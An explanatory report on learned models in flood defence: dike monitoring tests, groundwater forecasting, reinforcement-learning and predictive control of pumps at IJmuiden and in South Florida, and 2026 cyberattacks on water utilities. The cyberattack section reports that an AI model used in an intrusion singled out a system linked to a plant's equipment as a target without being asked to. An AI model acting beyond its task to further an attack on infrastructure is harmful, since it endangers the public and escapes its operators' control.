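LiveDike is a working sea dike that protects the port of Eemshaven in Groningen. Its instruments have monitored an 800-metre stretch since October 2009. Pyayt counts 56 sensor units, each combining several instruments, in four cross-sections. In *IT Lessons Learnt from Real Time Dike Monitoring*, Vonder and van der Waaij count 208 individual sensors and a fibre-optic cable.

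The LiveDike had not failed, so the researchers simulated a failure. The University of Amsterdam built a finite element model, which divides the dike into small pieces and calculates the forces and movements in each. The simulated dike had the LiveDike's shape but deliberately weaker soil, and the water rose steadily to 6.6 metres above mean sea level, below the crest at 9 metres. Neural Clouds learned from the first 460 time steps how fast the soil normally deformed. Pyayt reports that Neural Clouds' confidence dropped to zero more than 600 steps before the calculated stability reached the point of failure, at around step 1,100.

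The alarm therefore came within about 40 steps of the end of training, when the simulated dike first began to deform differently. Pyayt gives the lead time in simulation steps, not hours. The simulation also had uniform soil and no broken sensors, so the result is an upper limit on how well the method could work in a real dike.

### The IJkdijk tests of 2012

The strongest evidence comes from three test dikes at the IJkdijk in August and September 2012. Companies installed nine measuring systems and three systems for interpreting the data, and had to predict when and how each dike would fail. The East dike was 3.5 metres high and 15 metres long, with a sand core behind a clay embankment (De Vries et al.). The organisers filled a basin on one side of it in steps over six days.

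Pyayt combined a learned model, Neural Clouds, with a physical model to analyse the East dike. Siemens built a finite element model of the sound dike to calculate the expected pore pressure at each water level. Neural Clouds learned the normal region from these pairs of water level and pore pressure, then received the real measurements. The real and calculated water levels nearly matched, but the pore pressures diverged, and the confidence fell below the alarm threshold of 0.8.

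| Event at the East dike | Time | Before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| People see cracks near the top of the slope | 22 August, about 06:00 | 124 hours |
| Model gives a brief alarm (two readings) | 24 August, 15:06 | 67 hours |
| Main alarm begins | 25 August, 02:06 | 56 hours |
| Water flows out of the slope, which starts to slump | 26 August, afternoon | about 19 hours |
| Crest visibly sinks | 27 August, 09:30 | 48 minutes |
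| Water runs over the sunken crest | 27 August, 10:18 | 0 |

The 56-hour warning depended partly on the organisers' schedule. Eight hours after the main alarm, they decided to let the neighbouring West dike fail first and, if possible, to delay the collapse of the East dike. A river in flood might have made the same dike collapse sooner. The analysis also appears to have been done after the test, since the simulated water levels follow the organisers' logbook.

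*Combining data-driven methods with finite element analysis for flood early warning systems* (Pyayt, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2015) reports that the combined approach predicted the failures in these tests several days ahead, though for the East dike the warning came only a little over two days ahead. The tests cannot give a useful false-alarm rate because the organisers loaded every dike until it failed. To measure that rate, researchers would have to run the same system for years on dikes that hold.

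Combining the two kinds of model gets around the lack of failure data, but an alarm then shows only that the calculation and the measurements disagree. The cause could be a failing dike or a wrong assumption about the soil in the calculation. Siemens modelled a single cross-section and assumed the same soil along the whole dike, which is reasonable for 15 metres of dike built to a design but much less reasonable for kilometres of old river dike.

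Running detailed physical models continuously for thousands of kilometres of dikes would take a lot of computing time. Vonder and van der Waaij recommend running a lightweight anomaly detector continuously and starting the physical model only when the detector finds something unusual. The drawback is that a problem the detector misses never reaches the better model.

### Forecasting groundwater in North Holland

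HHNK compares its groundwater readings with limits calculated for each dike. According to HHNK's *Monitoring network*, its wells often stand in groups of three or four across a dike, and the limits apply to groundwater that is too low as well as too high. A peat dike can fail if it dries out and becomes too light to hold back a canal, as one did at Wilnis, near Utrecht, after a dry summer in 2003.

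A limit detects a problem that already exists, while a three-day forecast would give a water board time to send out inspectors. Van Eerden and colleagues at Leiden University and HHNK made such forecasts in a January 2026 study. Their software trains many types of model on each well's data and picks the best combination, so nobody has to tune a model by hand for every dike.

Models that also learned from other wells did best, provided a search procedure first chose wells that behaved alike. Predicting all the wells in a cross-section together did not consistently improve results, because their levels were often only weakly related. River forecasting models benefit similarly from training on many basins, though they seem to need less selection.

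The groundwater in a dike rises fastest when heavy rain falls on soil that is already nearly full of water. Such peaks are rare in the records, so one study used a separate model to estimate the chance of a peak on each coming day and passed this estimate to the main model. The average error during peaks fell by about 18%, a useful but modest improvement. Peak predictions improved in three quarters of the series, and the error over the whole test period hardly changed.

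Van Eerden and colleagues left the outside water level out of their model because earlier research had found that rain and evaporation matter most. This makes sense for canal dikes, where the water board keeps the level almost constant. On a river or sea dike, a flood would raise the outside water level and with it the groundwater, which the model cannot account for. The team also says that missing measurements and differing measurement intervals need further research before any operational use.

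### Faulty sensors, gaps and unfamiliar floods

An alarm can mean a failing dike or a failing sensor, and sensors fail often. At the LiveDike, a nearby lightning strike destroyed many of the electrical sensors, while the fibre-optic ones kept working. At the East dike, three pressure gauges responded late, probably because clay had got into their filters. Almost three days into that test, the organisers also discovered a 14-centimetre error in the water levels. Comparing neighbouring sensors helps identify faulty ones, because soil seldom changes at only one point, but this does not work if lightning destroys the whole group.

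Slow sensor drift is harder to detect than a sudden fault. Suppose a model predicts today's reading as 0.9 times yesterday's reading plus 0.1 times the level expected from the river and rain. If the sensor drifts upwards by 1 millimetre a day, after 300 days it reads 30 centimetres too high, but only about 3 centimetres above the prediction, because the prediction is based mostly on the previous day's faulty reading. A real, gradual rise in pore pressure would be just as hard to detect. With a model that uses only the river and rain, the reading would differ from the prediction by the full 30 centimetres, though such a model would usually be less accurate on ordinary days.

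Missing data cause a similar problem. Dikes often lie far from power lines and have poor mobile coverage, so readings can stop for hours. Most of the methods need evenly spaced readings, but Pyayt found gaps and irregular intervals in the data from a dike in Zeeland where the sensors should have sent a reading every five minutes. In *Signal analysis and anomaly detection for flood early warning systems* (2014), Pyayt, Kozionov and colleagues fill such gaps before looking for anomalies, and report that the method worked in a harmless piping experiment at that dike. But filling a gap with a straight line can leave the peak of a storm out of the record.

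Sensors also cover little of a dike. If HHNK's roughly 400 wells all stand in groups of three or four, they cover 100 to 133 cross-sections along 1,500 kilometres of dikes, an average of one every 11 to 15 kilometres. HHNK can put wells at the weakest places, but the wet patch that people saw on the Rhine dike in January 2011 was only 10 to 15 metres long. A patch that size could lie between the two instrumented cross-sections at the Stammerdijk, which are 100 metres apart. A fibre-optic cable takes a reading every metre or so along its length, but only at the depth where it lies.

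The most serious limitation is the lack of data from floods more extreme than any the dike has carried. As in the invented example above, a model that learns its normal region from ordinary water levels will classify every record flood as abnormal. Operators would then get alarms along the whole river just when they need to know which dike is in trouble. A prediction model may raise no alarm only because its extrapolation happens to match the readings. STOWA notes that some extrapolation is always necessary for the extreme conditions that dikes must withstand, and that there were no agreed alarm values for the quantities measured.

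Extrapolating from sensor readings to extreme floods affects spending as well as warnings. A new analysis with sensors costing €100,000 led Waternet, the Amsterdam water board, to cancel reinforcements worth €20 million. Such a saving is sound if the measured pore pressures still represent conditions in the dike during an extreme flood, which nobody can check until one occurs.

### What people on foot still find

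Dutch water boards inspect their dikes regularly, for example every month, and around the clock in very extreme weather. Patrols cover the whole dike, including the stretches between sensors, and notice things the sensors don't measure. STOWA considers visual inspection necessary for unexpected events and for finding sensors that have moved, because moving a sensor changes its readings even if the dike hasn't changed. Past causes of dike failure include ice and damage by people and animals, which a pressure gauge may register late or not at all.

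At the East dike, people saw the first cracks 68 hours before the learned model's main alarm. De Vries and colleagues think the cracks formed because the sand and clay settled as they got wet for the first time, and that the cracks then let more water in. An inspector who saw the cracks would have known that something was happening, but not that the dike would last another five days.

Patrols are least reliable in the final stage of a dike failure. The crest of the East dike visibly sank for only 48 minutes before water ran over it, and a clear breach followed ten minutes later. A patrol that passes every two hours could have missed the whole sequence, especially at night.

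## Controlling pumps and gates

Pumps and gates let a water manager act on a forecast. Lowering a canal before a storm makes room for the rain and reduces some of the load on the canal's dikes, but it uses electricity and leaves the canal too low if the rain doesn't come. A pumping station can use fixed switching levels, model predictive control, or a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

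| Method | What goes in | What the computer calculates | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed switching levels | Current water level | Whether the level has passed a start or stop mark | Pump on or off |
| Model predictive control | Current level; forecasts of inflow, tide and electricity price | The cheapest plan that keeps the level within its limits | A plan for the next day or so; the station carries out the first step |
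| Reinforcement learning | Usually the same as for predictive control | The estimated value of each possible action, from a trained network | The action with the highest value |

### How the three methods work

A pump with fixed switching levels might start when the water is 5 cm above its target and stop when the water returns to the target. The method needs only one working gauge, and staff know what the pump will do. But the pump reacts only to water that has already arrived, so water agencies add rules, based on experience, for how much water to release before a storm. In *FIDLAR*, a study of canals in South Florida, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2024) argue that agencies following such rules tend to release too much water or too little.

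Model predictive control calculates ahead with a model of the water system. The simplest model treats all the canals as one tank:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of open water

The North Sea Canal and the Amsterdam-Rhine Canal together have 36 million square metres of open water. An inflow of 100 cubic metres per second therefore raises them by 1 cm an hour if nothing flows out. The controller combines this water balance with the forecasts and searches for the cheapest plan that keeps the level within its limits. The station carries out the first step, measures the level again and repeats the calculation, which corrects small forecast errors. Because every update requires a new search, engineers usually keep the model simple.

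Reinforcement learning moves most of the computing to the training stage. Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, describe the training loop for simulated drinking water networks. The controller receives the pressures and pump speeds, then raises or lowers the speed of one pump or leaves them all as they are. The simulator calculates the new pressures, the program works out a reward, and the whole step becomes a training example. Over many repetitions, a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action:

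value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best next action

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the controller gives to later rewards. Suppose an hour of full pumping costs €350, each hour above the water-level limit adds a penalty of 3,500, and γ is 0.75 per hour. If the water will pass the limit in the next hour, the penalty counts as 0.75 × 3,500 = 2,625, which is more than the cost of pumping, so pumping now is worthwhile. If the water will pass the limit in 24 hours, the penalty counts as only 3,500 × 0.75²⁴, or about 3.5, and the controller leaves the pumps off.

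### Pumping before a storm

In a hypothetical low-lying area, 5% of the surface is open water. In one day 60 mm of rain falls, the soil holds 30 mm and the pumps remove 14 mm. The remaining 16 mm collects in the ditches and canals. Because these cover only 5% of the area, their water level rises 20 times as much, by 32 cm.

If operators lower the water by 10 cm before the storm, it ends up only 22 cm above its normal level. Those 10 cm are equivalent to 5 mm of water over the whole area, so the pumps must start about eight and a half hours early. With fixed switching levels, the pumps would start only once the ditches were rising, and the water would rise the full 32 cm. Predictive control would schedule the early start if the forecast was right and a 32 cm rise exceeded the limits. A trained controller would do the same only if its training had covered such storms and its discount factor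 gave enough weight to a flood many hours away.

If the forecast had been for half the rain, there would have been no reason to pump early, because the soil could have absorbed all 30 mm. In this area, early pumping helps only when more than 44 mm falls, the most the soil and pumps can handle together. Averaging forecasts can hide that risk. If there is a 30% chance of 60 mm and a 70% chance of 30 mm, the average is 39 mm. A controller that plans for the average leaves the pumps off, despite the 30% chance of a 32 cm rise. AI weather models that smooth out heavy rain, as GraphCast does, would cause the same mistake. Planning for each possible forecast separately avoids it but multiplies the computing required.

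### The pumps and gate at IJmuiden

The pumping station and gate at IJmuiden drain the North Sea Canal and the Amsterdam-Rhine Canal into the sea. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reinforcement learning for water system control*, Lambregts (2022) trained a controller for the pumps and gate and compared it with predictive control, entirely in simulation.

The gate costs almost nothing to use, but it can open only when the canal stands at least 12 cm above the sea. The six pumps can move 260 cubic metres per second and run only when the sea is at least as high as the canal. About two thirds of the water leaves through the gate. The canal should stay between 0.55 and 0.30 metres below the Dutch reference level. If it rises to 0.20 metres below, operators close off Amsterdam's city canals, where flooding starts at 0.15 metres below.

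Every hour the controller receives 72 numbers, including the current water levels, the expected inflow and tides for the next 48 hours, and 48 hourly electricity prices. It then chooses between no outflow, ten pumping rates and a series of gate settings. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity. For every hour the canal's water level is outside its limits, the reward also subtracts a penalty of at least ten times the cost of an hour of full pumping at the highest price in the forecast. The penalty is much smaller when the level is within the limits but away from its target of 0.40 metres below the reference level.

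Lambregts tested both controllers on data from 2019 and 2020, which the training had not used.

| | Trained controller | Predictive control | Recorded operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping cost over two years | €116,000 | €74,000 | roughly €795,000 |
| Time outside the limits | 0.3% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| Highest level (metres below reference) | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.28 |
| Lowest level (metres below reference) | 0.535 | 0.737 | 0.60 |
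| Computing time | 37 seconds | 3.6 hours | – |

The trained controller kept the water level within its limits except for about 53 hours in two years, when the water rose at most 3.5 cm above the upper limit. It planned about 300 times faster than predictive control, but its energy cost was about 50% higher.

The trained controller's advantage on water levels comes partly from fixed rules that Lambregts added for the test. It had to stop all outflow when the water fell to 0.53 metres below the reference level, and discharge as much as possible when it rose to 0.32 metres below. The predictive controller had no rule to stop outflow and twice drained the canal far below its lower limit. It exceeded the upper limit about 2% of the time, often by less than a centimetre.

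The recorded operation broke the limits less often than either controller. Its estimated cost is very uncertain, because Lambregts inferred past discharges from changes in the water level and used prices from a market where the station did not buy its electricity. The table therefore cannot show how much either controller would save at the real station.

The trained controller cost more than predictive control because it pumped when the canal was high, largely regardless of the electricity price. It also failed to lower the canal before the largest inflow of the test period, more than 300 cubic metres per second in February 2020, whereas predictive control lowered it during the two days before. Lambregts suggests that such events were too rare in training. The discount factor is another likely reason. It was 0.75 per hour, as in the example above, so a penalty a day away had almost no influence,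 even though the inputs included the forecast.

Predictive control is slower, but it needed under five minutes for a two-week plan, which Lambregts considers fast enough for the present model. A faster controller would be useful for comparing many possible forecasts or for modelling the canals in more detail. But a more detailed model would also slow training, which took 1.28 million simulated hours. At one second per simulated hour, the simulation alone would take about 15 days.

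Both controllers had an easier task than they would at a real station. They received measured inflows and tides instead of forecasts. In extreme weather, sea level forecasts are accurate only about 12 hours ahead. The simulated pumps also reached full power instantly, whereas starting all six pumps at the real station takes up to 25 minutes.

### Learned schedules in South Florida

FIDLAR (Forecast-Informed Deep Learning Architecture), developed by Shi and colleagues, consists of two neural networks, the Flood Evaluator and the Flood Manager. The Evaluator is a learned simulator. It takes the past 72 hours of measurements, the expected rain and tide, and a schedule for the gates and pumps, and predicts water levels at four places for the next 24 hours. The Manager takes the same measurements and forecasts and produces a schedule.

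The team first trained the Evaluator on hourly records from 2010 to 2020, holding back the last fifth for testing, and then fixed its weights. To train the Manager, they fed its schedules into the Evaluator and calculated a penalty for predicted levels above 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) or below zero. The lower threshold discourages the Manager from preventing floods by emptying the canals, which farms, boats and wildlife need. Both networks are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each of the Manager's weights would affect the penalty, and adjust the weights to reduce it. This takes far fewer trials than testing schedules one by one.

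| Results at one canal station | Recorded operation | Genetic algorithm | FIDLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours above 3.5 feet | 96 | 86 | 22 |
| Hours below zero | 1,346 | 454 | 299 |
| Computing time | – | about 30 hours (estimate) | 4.9 seconds |

The genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best schedules found so far, used the same Evaluator. A version that used HEC-RAS, a process-based river model, took too long to finish.

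These results are weaker evidence than they appear because they compare measurements with predictions. The hours above the threshold for recorded operation come from gauges, while those for FIDLAR come from the Evaluator, the network used to train the Manager. The Evaluator was accurate for schedules people had actually used. Its average error was about 1.2 cm, and it predicted 100 hours above the threshold, compared with 96 measured. Nobody has measured its accuracy for the Manager's schedules, which may be quite different.

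The table also gives the predicted water level at only one hour into each plan, and every plan starts from recorded conditions. When the recorded water exceeded the threshold, it was only about 5 cm too high on average, which a gate might plausibly correct in an hour. But the test does not show what would happen if FIDLAR ran the canals throughout a storm, when each plan would start from the results of the previous one.

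The Manager's gate schedules peaked at low tide, when water can flow out to sea, and its calculations gave most weight to the coming high tides, which suggests that it learned something physically sensible. In the doctoral thesis *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*, Shi (2025) adds that the method covers only one section of river, with no gates between the measuring stations, and that nobody had tested it in real life.

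### A German coastal polder

Learned models can also supply forecasts to a conventional optimiser, which makes the plan. *Integrated modelling and control optimization for adaptive drainage management in coastal lowlands* (Müller, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, under development for a polder on the German coast. Deep learning models forecast drainage volumes and water levels, and fast surrogate models approximate the drainage process and the supply of wind energy. An optimiser then schedules the main sluices and pumps using mixed-integer linear programming, which can handle both on/off choices and continuous quantities such as flow.

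Their conference abstract reports that the system lowered costs by moving pumping to times when plenty of energy was available, while still meeting the drainage goals. It gives no figures for the savings or the water levels. Specialists on site now run the drainage, using their experience and their reading of the weather and tide forecasts.

This design keeps the water-level limits as explicit constraints, which engineers can read and change without retraining. A bad learned forecast would still lead to a bad plan, but staff could compare the forecast with gauge readings.

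### Control in live operation

The IJmuiden, South Florida and German results all come from models, but real stations have used predictive control for some time. At IJmuiden in 2022, a predictive controller planned 24 hours ahead, using electricity that Rijkswaterstaat had bought at least a month earlier. Delfland's canal pumps also run automatically, on estimates from a process-based model. Lambregts wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning was not yet in operational use for a water system like IJmuiden, and in 2025 Löffler still found only limited use of it outside sewage treatment.

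Dutch water boards are moving from computer advice for their large pumping stations towards automatic control of every pump and gate in a system. *Development of Control Systems for Drainage in Polder Landscapes* (Van Nooijen, Kolechkina and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at the water board HHNK. Staff remain responsible for the water and must decide when to override the automatic system, so they need to understand its behaviour well enough to recognise when it is wrong.

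A fixed switching level meets that requirement easily. With predictive control, staff can at least see the forecast, the limits and the plan calculated from them. A controller like the one for IJmuiden outputs a value for each action without a reason. Lambregts' controller can produce a plan for days ahead, which staff could inspect and adjust before carrying it out, but they would still have to work out why the plan leaves the pumps off.

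### How a controller can go wrong

An optimiser searches for plans with good predicted results, and some plans have good predictions only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 100 plans would all leave a canal 20 cm above normal, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The plan with the best prediction will then appear to leave the canal only about 12 or 13 cm above normal, because the search has picked the largest error in the favourable direction. Training a controller in a learned simulator has the same effect, and can favour schedules unlike any in the records, for which the simulator is least reliable.

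The simulator in the IJmuiden study checked only at the start of each hour whether the gate could open, so one plan for December 2019 kept the gate open for a full hour although the sea level would have allowed this for only about ten minutes. The simulator also assumed the same water level everywhere, from IJmuiden to Amsterdam and beyond. According to van Nooijen and colleagues, in HHNK's long, flat canals the level in the centre can differ noticeably from the level near the pumps. A controller trained on a simulator with a single water level could bring the water down at the pumping station and leave it too high in a town further away.

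Testing a finished schedule in a different simulator would expose some of these errors. HEC-RAS took 45 minutes to simulate the South Florida test data, which is too slow for thousands of trial schedules but fast enough to check one final set. Its average error on the recorded schedules was about 5 cm, more than four times the Evaluator's. But the Manager has not been trained against HEC-RAS, so its schedules would not tend to benefit from HEC-RAS's errors.

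The IJmuiden reward did not penalize pump wear, and the controller often switched from no pumping to nearly full power and back, which would damage real pumps. The reward also included a small penalty for deviating from the target level, which discouraged the controller from using the full range between the limits. When Lambregts removed this penalty, the two-year cost fell from €116,000 to €102,000 and the time outside the limits fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

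Hajgató and colleagues score a drinking water network by a weighted sum of three goals, whose weights they call arbitrary. Half the score is the share of network points with acceptable pressure, and five sixteenths is pump efficiency. Pump settings that leave 10% of the points with unacceptable pressure can score as well as settings that give every point acceptable pressure, if their efficiency ratio is 0.16 higher. The score also treats a point with slightly low pressure the same as one with almost no pressure.

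Writing down the right goals is even harder for a water board. Van Nooijen and colleagues report that policy reaches HHNK's controllers only through upper and lower limits on the water level in each area. Those limits are often impossible to keep or stricter than necessary, and briefly exceeding one can be the best choice for the region as a whole. Of four documents describing existing control systems, only one clearly connected the controls to policy goals. This problem affects predictive control as much as reinforcement learning, since both optimise the goals engineers write down.

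Pumps can fail when operators need them most. In the low-lying area example, losing half the pumping capacity would leave 23 mm of water instead of 16, and the ditches would rise 46 cm instead of 32. Lambregts' simulator treats the six pumps at IJmuiden as one large pump, so the controller never learned to work with one out of service. Lambregts recommends modelling each pump separately and blocking broken ones, so that the plan uses only working pumps.

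Water levels outside the training data are a problem for controllers as well as forecasting models. The South Florida records range from −1.25 to 4.05 feet, and the highest level is only about 17 cm above the flood threshold. The Evaluator therefore has no examples of a worse flood, and the Manager learned from the Evaluator. A process-based simulator can create conditions that never occurred. Lambregts started some training runs with the canal already outside its limits and added artificial periods of high inflow. The benefit depends on the simulator's equations holding at those levels, and the single-tank model does not show water spreading into Amsterdam's streets.

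### Hard limits and fallback control

The simplest safeguard is to limit what the controller can decide. At IJmuiden, the live system in 2022 automatically stopped all outflow when the canal came within 2 cm of its lower limit, even if the predictive controller had planned otherwise. Lambregts' forced actions extend this idea to the upper limit. The simulator also blocked any action that was impossible at the current sea level, such as pumping when the pumps could not run.

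The controller performed far better when Lambregts applied the forced actions only in testing. During training, it had to make bad decisions near the limits to learn from their results. This is an advantage of training in simulation, because nobody would let a controller make those mistakes on a real canal.

A station also needs a fallback for when the calculation fails. In one of Lambregts' test weeks, with negative electricity prices, the predictive controller's software could not find a solution. A forecast feed can also stop, and a faulty gauge or an attacker can send false readings. Fixed switching levels are a suitable fallback because they need no forecast or optimiser, though they still need a reliable level reading. Returning to them means giving up early pumping and losing the 10 cm it gained in the example.

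For South Florida, Shi proposes keeping people in the process as a safeguard. Staff need around six hours to adjust the gates, so software would smooth the hourly schedule into six-hour blocks with the same total. Staff could then carry out the plan by hand, but the smoothing could remove much of the benefit. Six hours is about half a tidal cycle, so a gate that should open at low tide and close at high tide might stay partly open for both.

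Hard limits cannot add pumping capacity. If 300 cubic metres per second flow into the canals at IJmuiden while the sea is too high to open the gate, the pumps can remove at most 260, so the canals rise by 0.4 cm an hour. If a rule forces full pumping 2 cm below the upper limit, the water still passes the limit five hours later. The controller therefore has to start lowering the canals well before the rule applies.

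## Cyberattacks on water systems and on their data

Fixed switching levels and hard limits protect a canal only while the water board controls the computer that applies them. In 2026 attackers took that control from several American water utilities. Most of the known victims supply drinking water or handle sewage, but their pumps and valves run on programmable logic controllers, the same kind of small industrial computer that runs drainage pumps.

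### Interference with controllers in 2026

Seven US agencies issued a joint warning on 7 April 2026 and updated it on 22 July. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), they assessed that a group affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers in the water, energy and local government sectors since at least March. The attackers altered the data on operators' screens. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without operators knowing. In a few cases the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money. A group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard had compromised at least 75 devices in a similar campaign that began in November 2023.

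A larger wave of attacks followed within days of the update, hitting more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota between 26 and 28 July. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and some of the activity degraded their operations, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some utilities lost the ability to monitor or control their equipment. The reported effects also included loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and flooding, though the notice does not specify what flooded. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, linked the attacks to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

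When Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, lost a pump, workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (ASIS International, 2026) gives the time as 90 minutes and adds that the town's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so residents never lost service. In Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the controllers and ran the sites by hand until they resolved the breach.

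CISA said in August that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Nobody has published how many of those systems the attackers got into. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with its own bulletin about boil-water notices unless it counts only disruptions affecting much more than a town as significant. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* mentions some operational disruptions but no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

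The April warning formally attributes the earlier interference to a group affiliated with Iran, but the FBI's July notice does not identify a culprit. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported on 31 July that Minnesota officials had yet to identify the attackers. The same day, several unnamed US officials said that intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). By 12 August, McLaughlin writes, the government had still not officially named anyone, and neither Iran nor the best-known Iranian hacking groups had claimed the attacks. Iran is therefore the leading suspect for the July attacks, based on the officials' statements, the timing and the earlier campaigns.

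### Attackers who use AI

Neither the FBI notice nor CISA's July bulletin mentions AI. The clearest case of an AI-assisted attack on a water utility comes from Mexico. In 2025 and 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations there, including the Monterrey region's water and drainage utility, and used commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to do much of the work. The security company Dragos analysed the campaign and found no evidence that the attacker had compromised operational systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

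*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (Snow, 2026) describes an attack on a water utility by someone who had shown no expertise in industrial control. An AI model used in the attack identified a system connected to the plant's equipment as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for one. The attempt to get into that system failed. The security company Dragos saw only known methods of attack, carried out faster. For a utility, this mainly shortens the time between a break-in to its office network and the first attempt to reach the plant's equipment, in this case to a matter of hours.

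On 5 December the FBI warned of the same trend more broadly in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, and a shift towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.) The bureau neither identified the attackers nor announced any arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Its summary of the campaigns does not single out water utilities, so the warning is evidence about the general threat but does not show that anyone has used these methods on a dike or a pumping station.

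### Where a learned model adds exposure

If AI was involved in any of these cases, the attackers were the ones using it. No publicly known incident appears to have involved tampering with a learned model that a water authority used for forecasting, dike monitoring or control. Attackers probably had no need to tamper with one, since the July attackers went for poorly protected equipment and few utilities let a learned model control anything. Tampering may also have gone unnoticed, because a utility could mistake it for an ordinary bad forecast.

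A learned model depends on four parts of a water system, and interference with each has a different effect.

| Part of the system | What the model takes from it | Likely effect of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Current levels, flows and pressures | A wrong forecast or pumping plan, until the readings are right again |
| Training records | Years of past readings | An error that lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data |
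| Outside suppliers | The model itself, its updates, weather forecasts, often the computer it runs on | The same fault at several customers, which they may be unable to repair themselves |
| Network links | A path from the instruments to the model, sometimes with a path back to the pumps | An extra route into the control network |

If a gauge reads a canal's level 10 cm too low, the operator's screen shows the wrong level, a pump with fixed switching levels starts late, and a learned controller plans as if the canal could hold more water than it can. An operator who checks the controller's plan against the screen will see no conflict, because both use the same reading. A broken sensor can cause the same problem without an attacker, but it does not normally switch off the alarms as well, as the attackers did in the campaign described in the April warning. Operators can guard against this with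 a measurement that does not pass through the same equipment, such as a second gauge on a separate connection or a marked post that someone reads on site.

Cyberattacks can also distort the records later used to train models. The archives of the utilities hit in July 2026 now contain hours in which pumps stood still or readings stopped for reasons unrelated to the water. A model trained on those hours would treat them as ordinary operation unless staff mark and remove them. The archives are also worth stealing, because an attacker could use years of detailed operating data to learn how a plant works.

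Suppliers were already a weak point before learned models came into use. The FBI noticed that several victims in July had similar network setups provided by third parties, which may have helped attackers who breached one customer breach others. CISA found supplier-installed connections that might be missing from the utilities' own records. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organisation, urges utilities to keep their own copy of the controller software, because some may need their contractor's help to restore it. A learned model adds at least one more supplier, and few water boards could rebuild such a model themselves.

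The risk from network links depends on what the system does. The algorithm that looks for cracks in drone photographs of Dutch dikes needs no connection to a pump. A river forecast like the one for the Roer needs live gauge data, but an expert reads the result before anyone acts. A learned controller, or a learned forecast that feeds straight into automatic pumping, needs data from the control network and a way to send commands back. An attacker who took over such a system could move water, while tampering with the crack detector could at most hide a crack that inspectors on foot might still find.

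### Detecting an attack from the water data

Water obeys physical laws, so an intruder who changes some readings may make them inconsistent with the others. If pumps remove 50 cubic metres per second from canals with 10 million square metres of open water, while 20 cubic metres per second flow in, the level should fall by about 1.1 cm an hour. If the gauge shows no change after six hours, something is wrong with the pumps, the inflow estimate or the gauge. A detector can make this comparison with a process-based model, or it can learn from past data which combinations of readings are normal, as the dike monitoring systems do.

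The best-known test of such detectors is BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, whose organisers published the results in 2018. Seven teams received hourly data from a simulated drinking water network, including a year without attacks, and then had to find seven attacks in new data. The winning team compared the readings with a hydraulic simulation of the network. Its detector found all seven attacks, flagged about 95% of the hours under attack and gave false alarms in about 0.3% of normal hours. Another team's detector, which relied on a learned model, also found all seven attacks but gave false alarms in about 32% of normal hours, or nearly eight hours a day. The weakest entry found three attacks.

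Even the winner's false alarm rate could be a burden in practice. Attacks took up about a fifth of the test period, so nearly every alarm was correct. If a utility instead suffered one 48-hour attack in ten years, the same detector would flag about 46 of those hours and about 260 normal ones, so about 85% of the flagged hours would be false alarms. Most warnings of a 100-year flood are wrong for the same reason, because the event is so rare. A utility could handle 26 falsely flagged hours a year if each took a few minutes to check, but not if each meant sending someone to a remote pumping station.

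Detecting attacks is also easier in the competition than on a real network. A simulated network has no drifting sensors or missing data, and the winner's simulation is much closer to the one that produced the data than any model is to a real system. Drinking water demand follows a daily rhythm, which makes unusual readings easy to spot, but the water level in a polder depends on the weather. A learned detector there would probably raise false alarms in a record flood, as some dike monitors would. An alarm also does not identify the cause, since a burst pipe or a faulty gauge can look much like an intrusion.

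More recent work is moving from competitions to working utilities. The Water Watch Center, a joint project of the US rural water association and volunteers from the hacker conference DEF CON, pays security companies to provide small utilities with free intrusion detection. Geller (2026) explains in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural utilities usually have no security experts on staff. The center's partners are also working with Vanderbilt University, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that would defend water equipment in real time. Neither Geller nor McLaughlin reports detection rates or false alarm counts, which a utility needs to judge how far to trust such a system.

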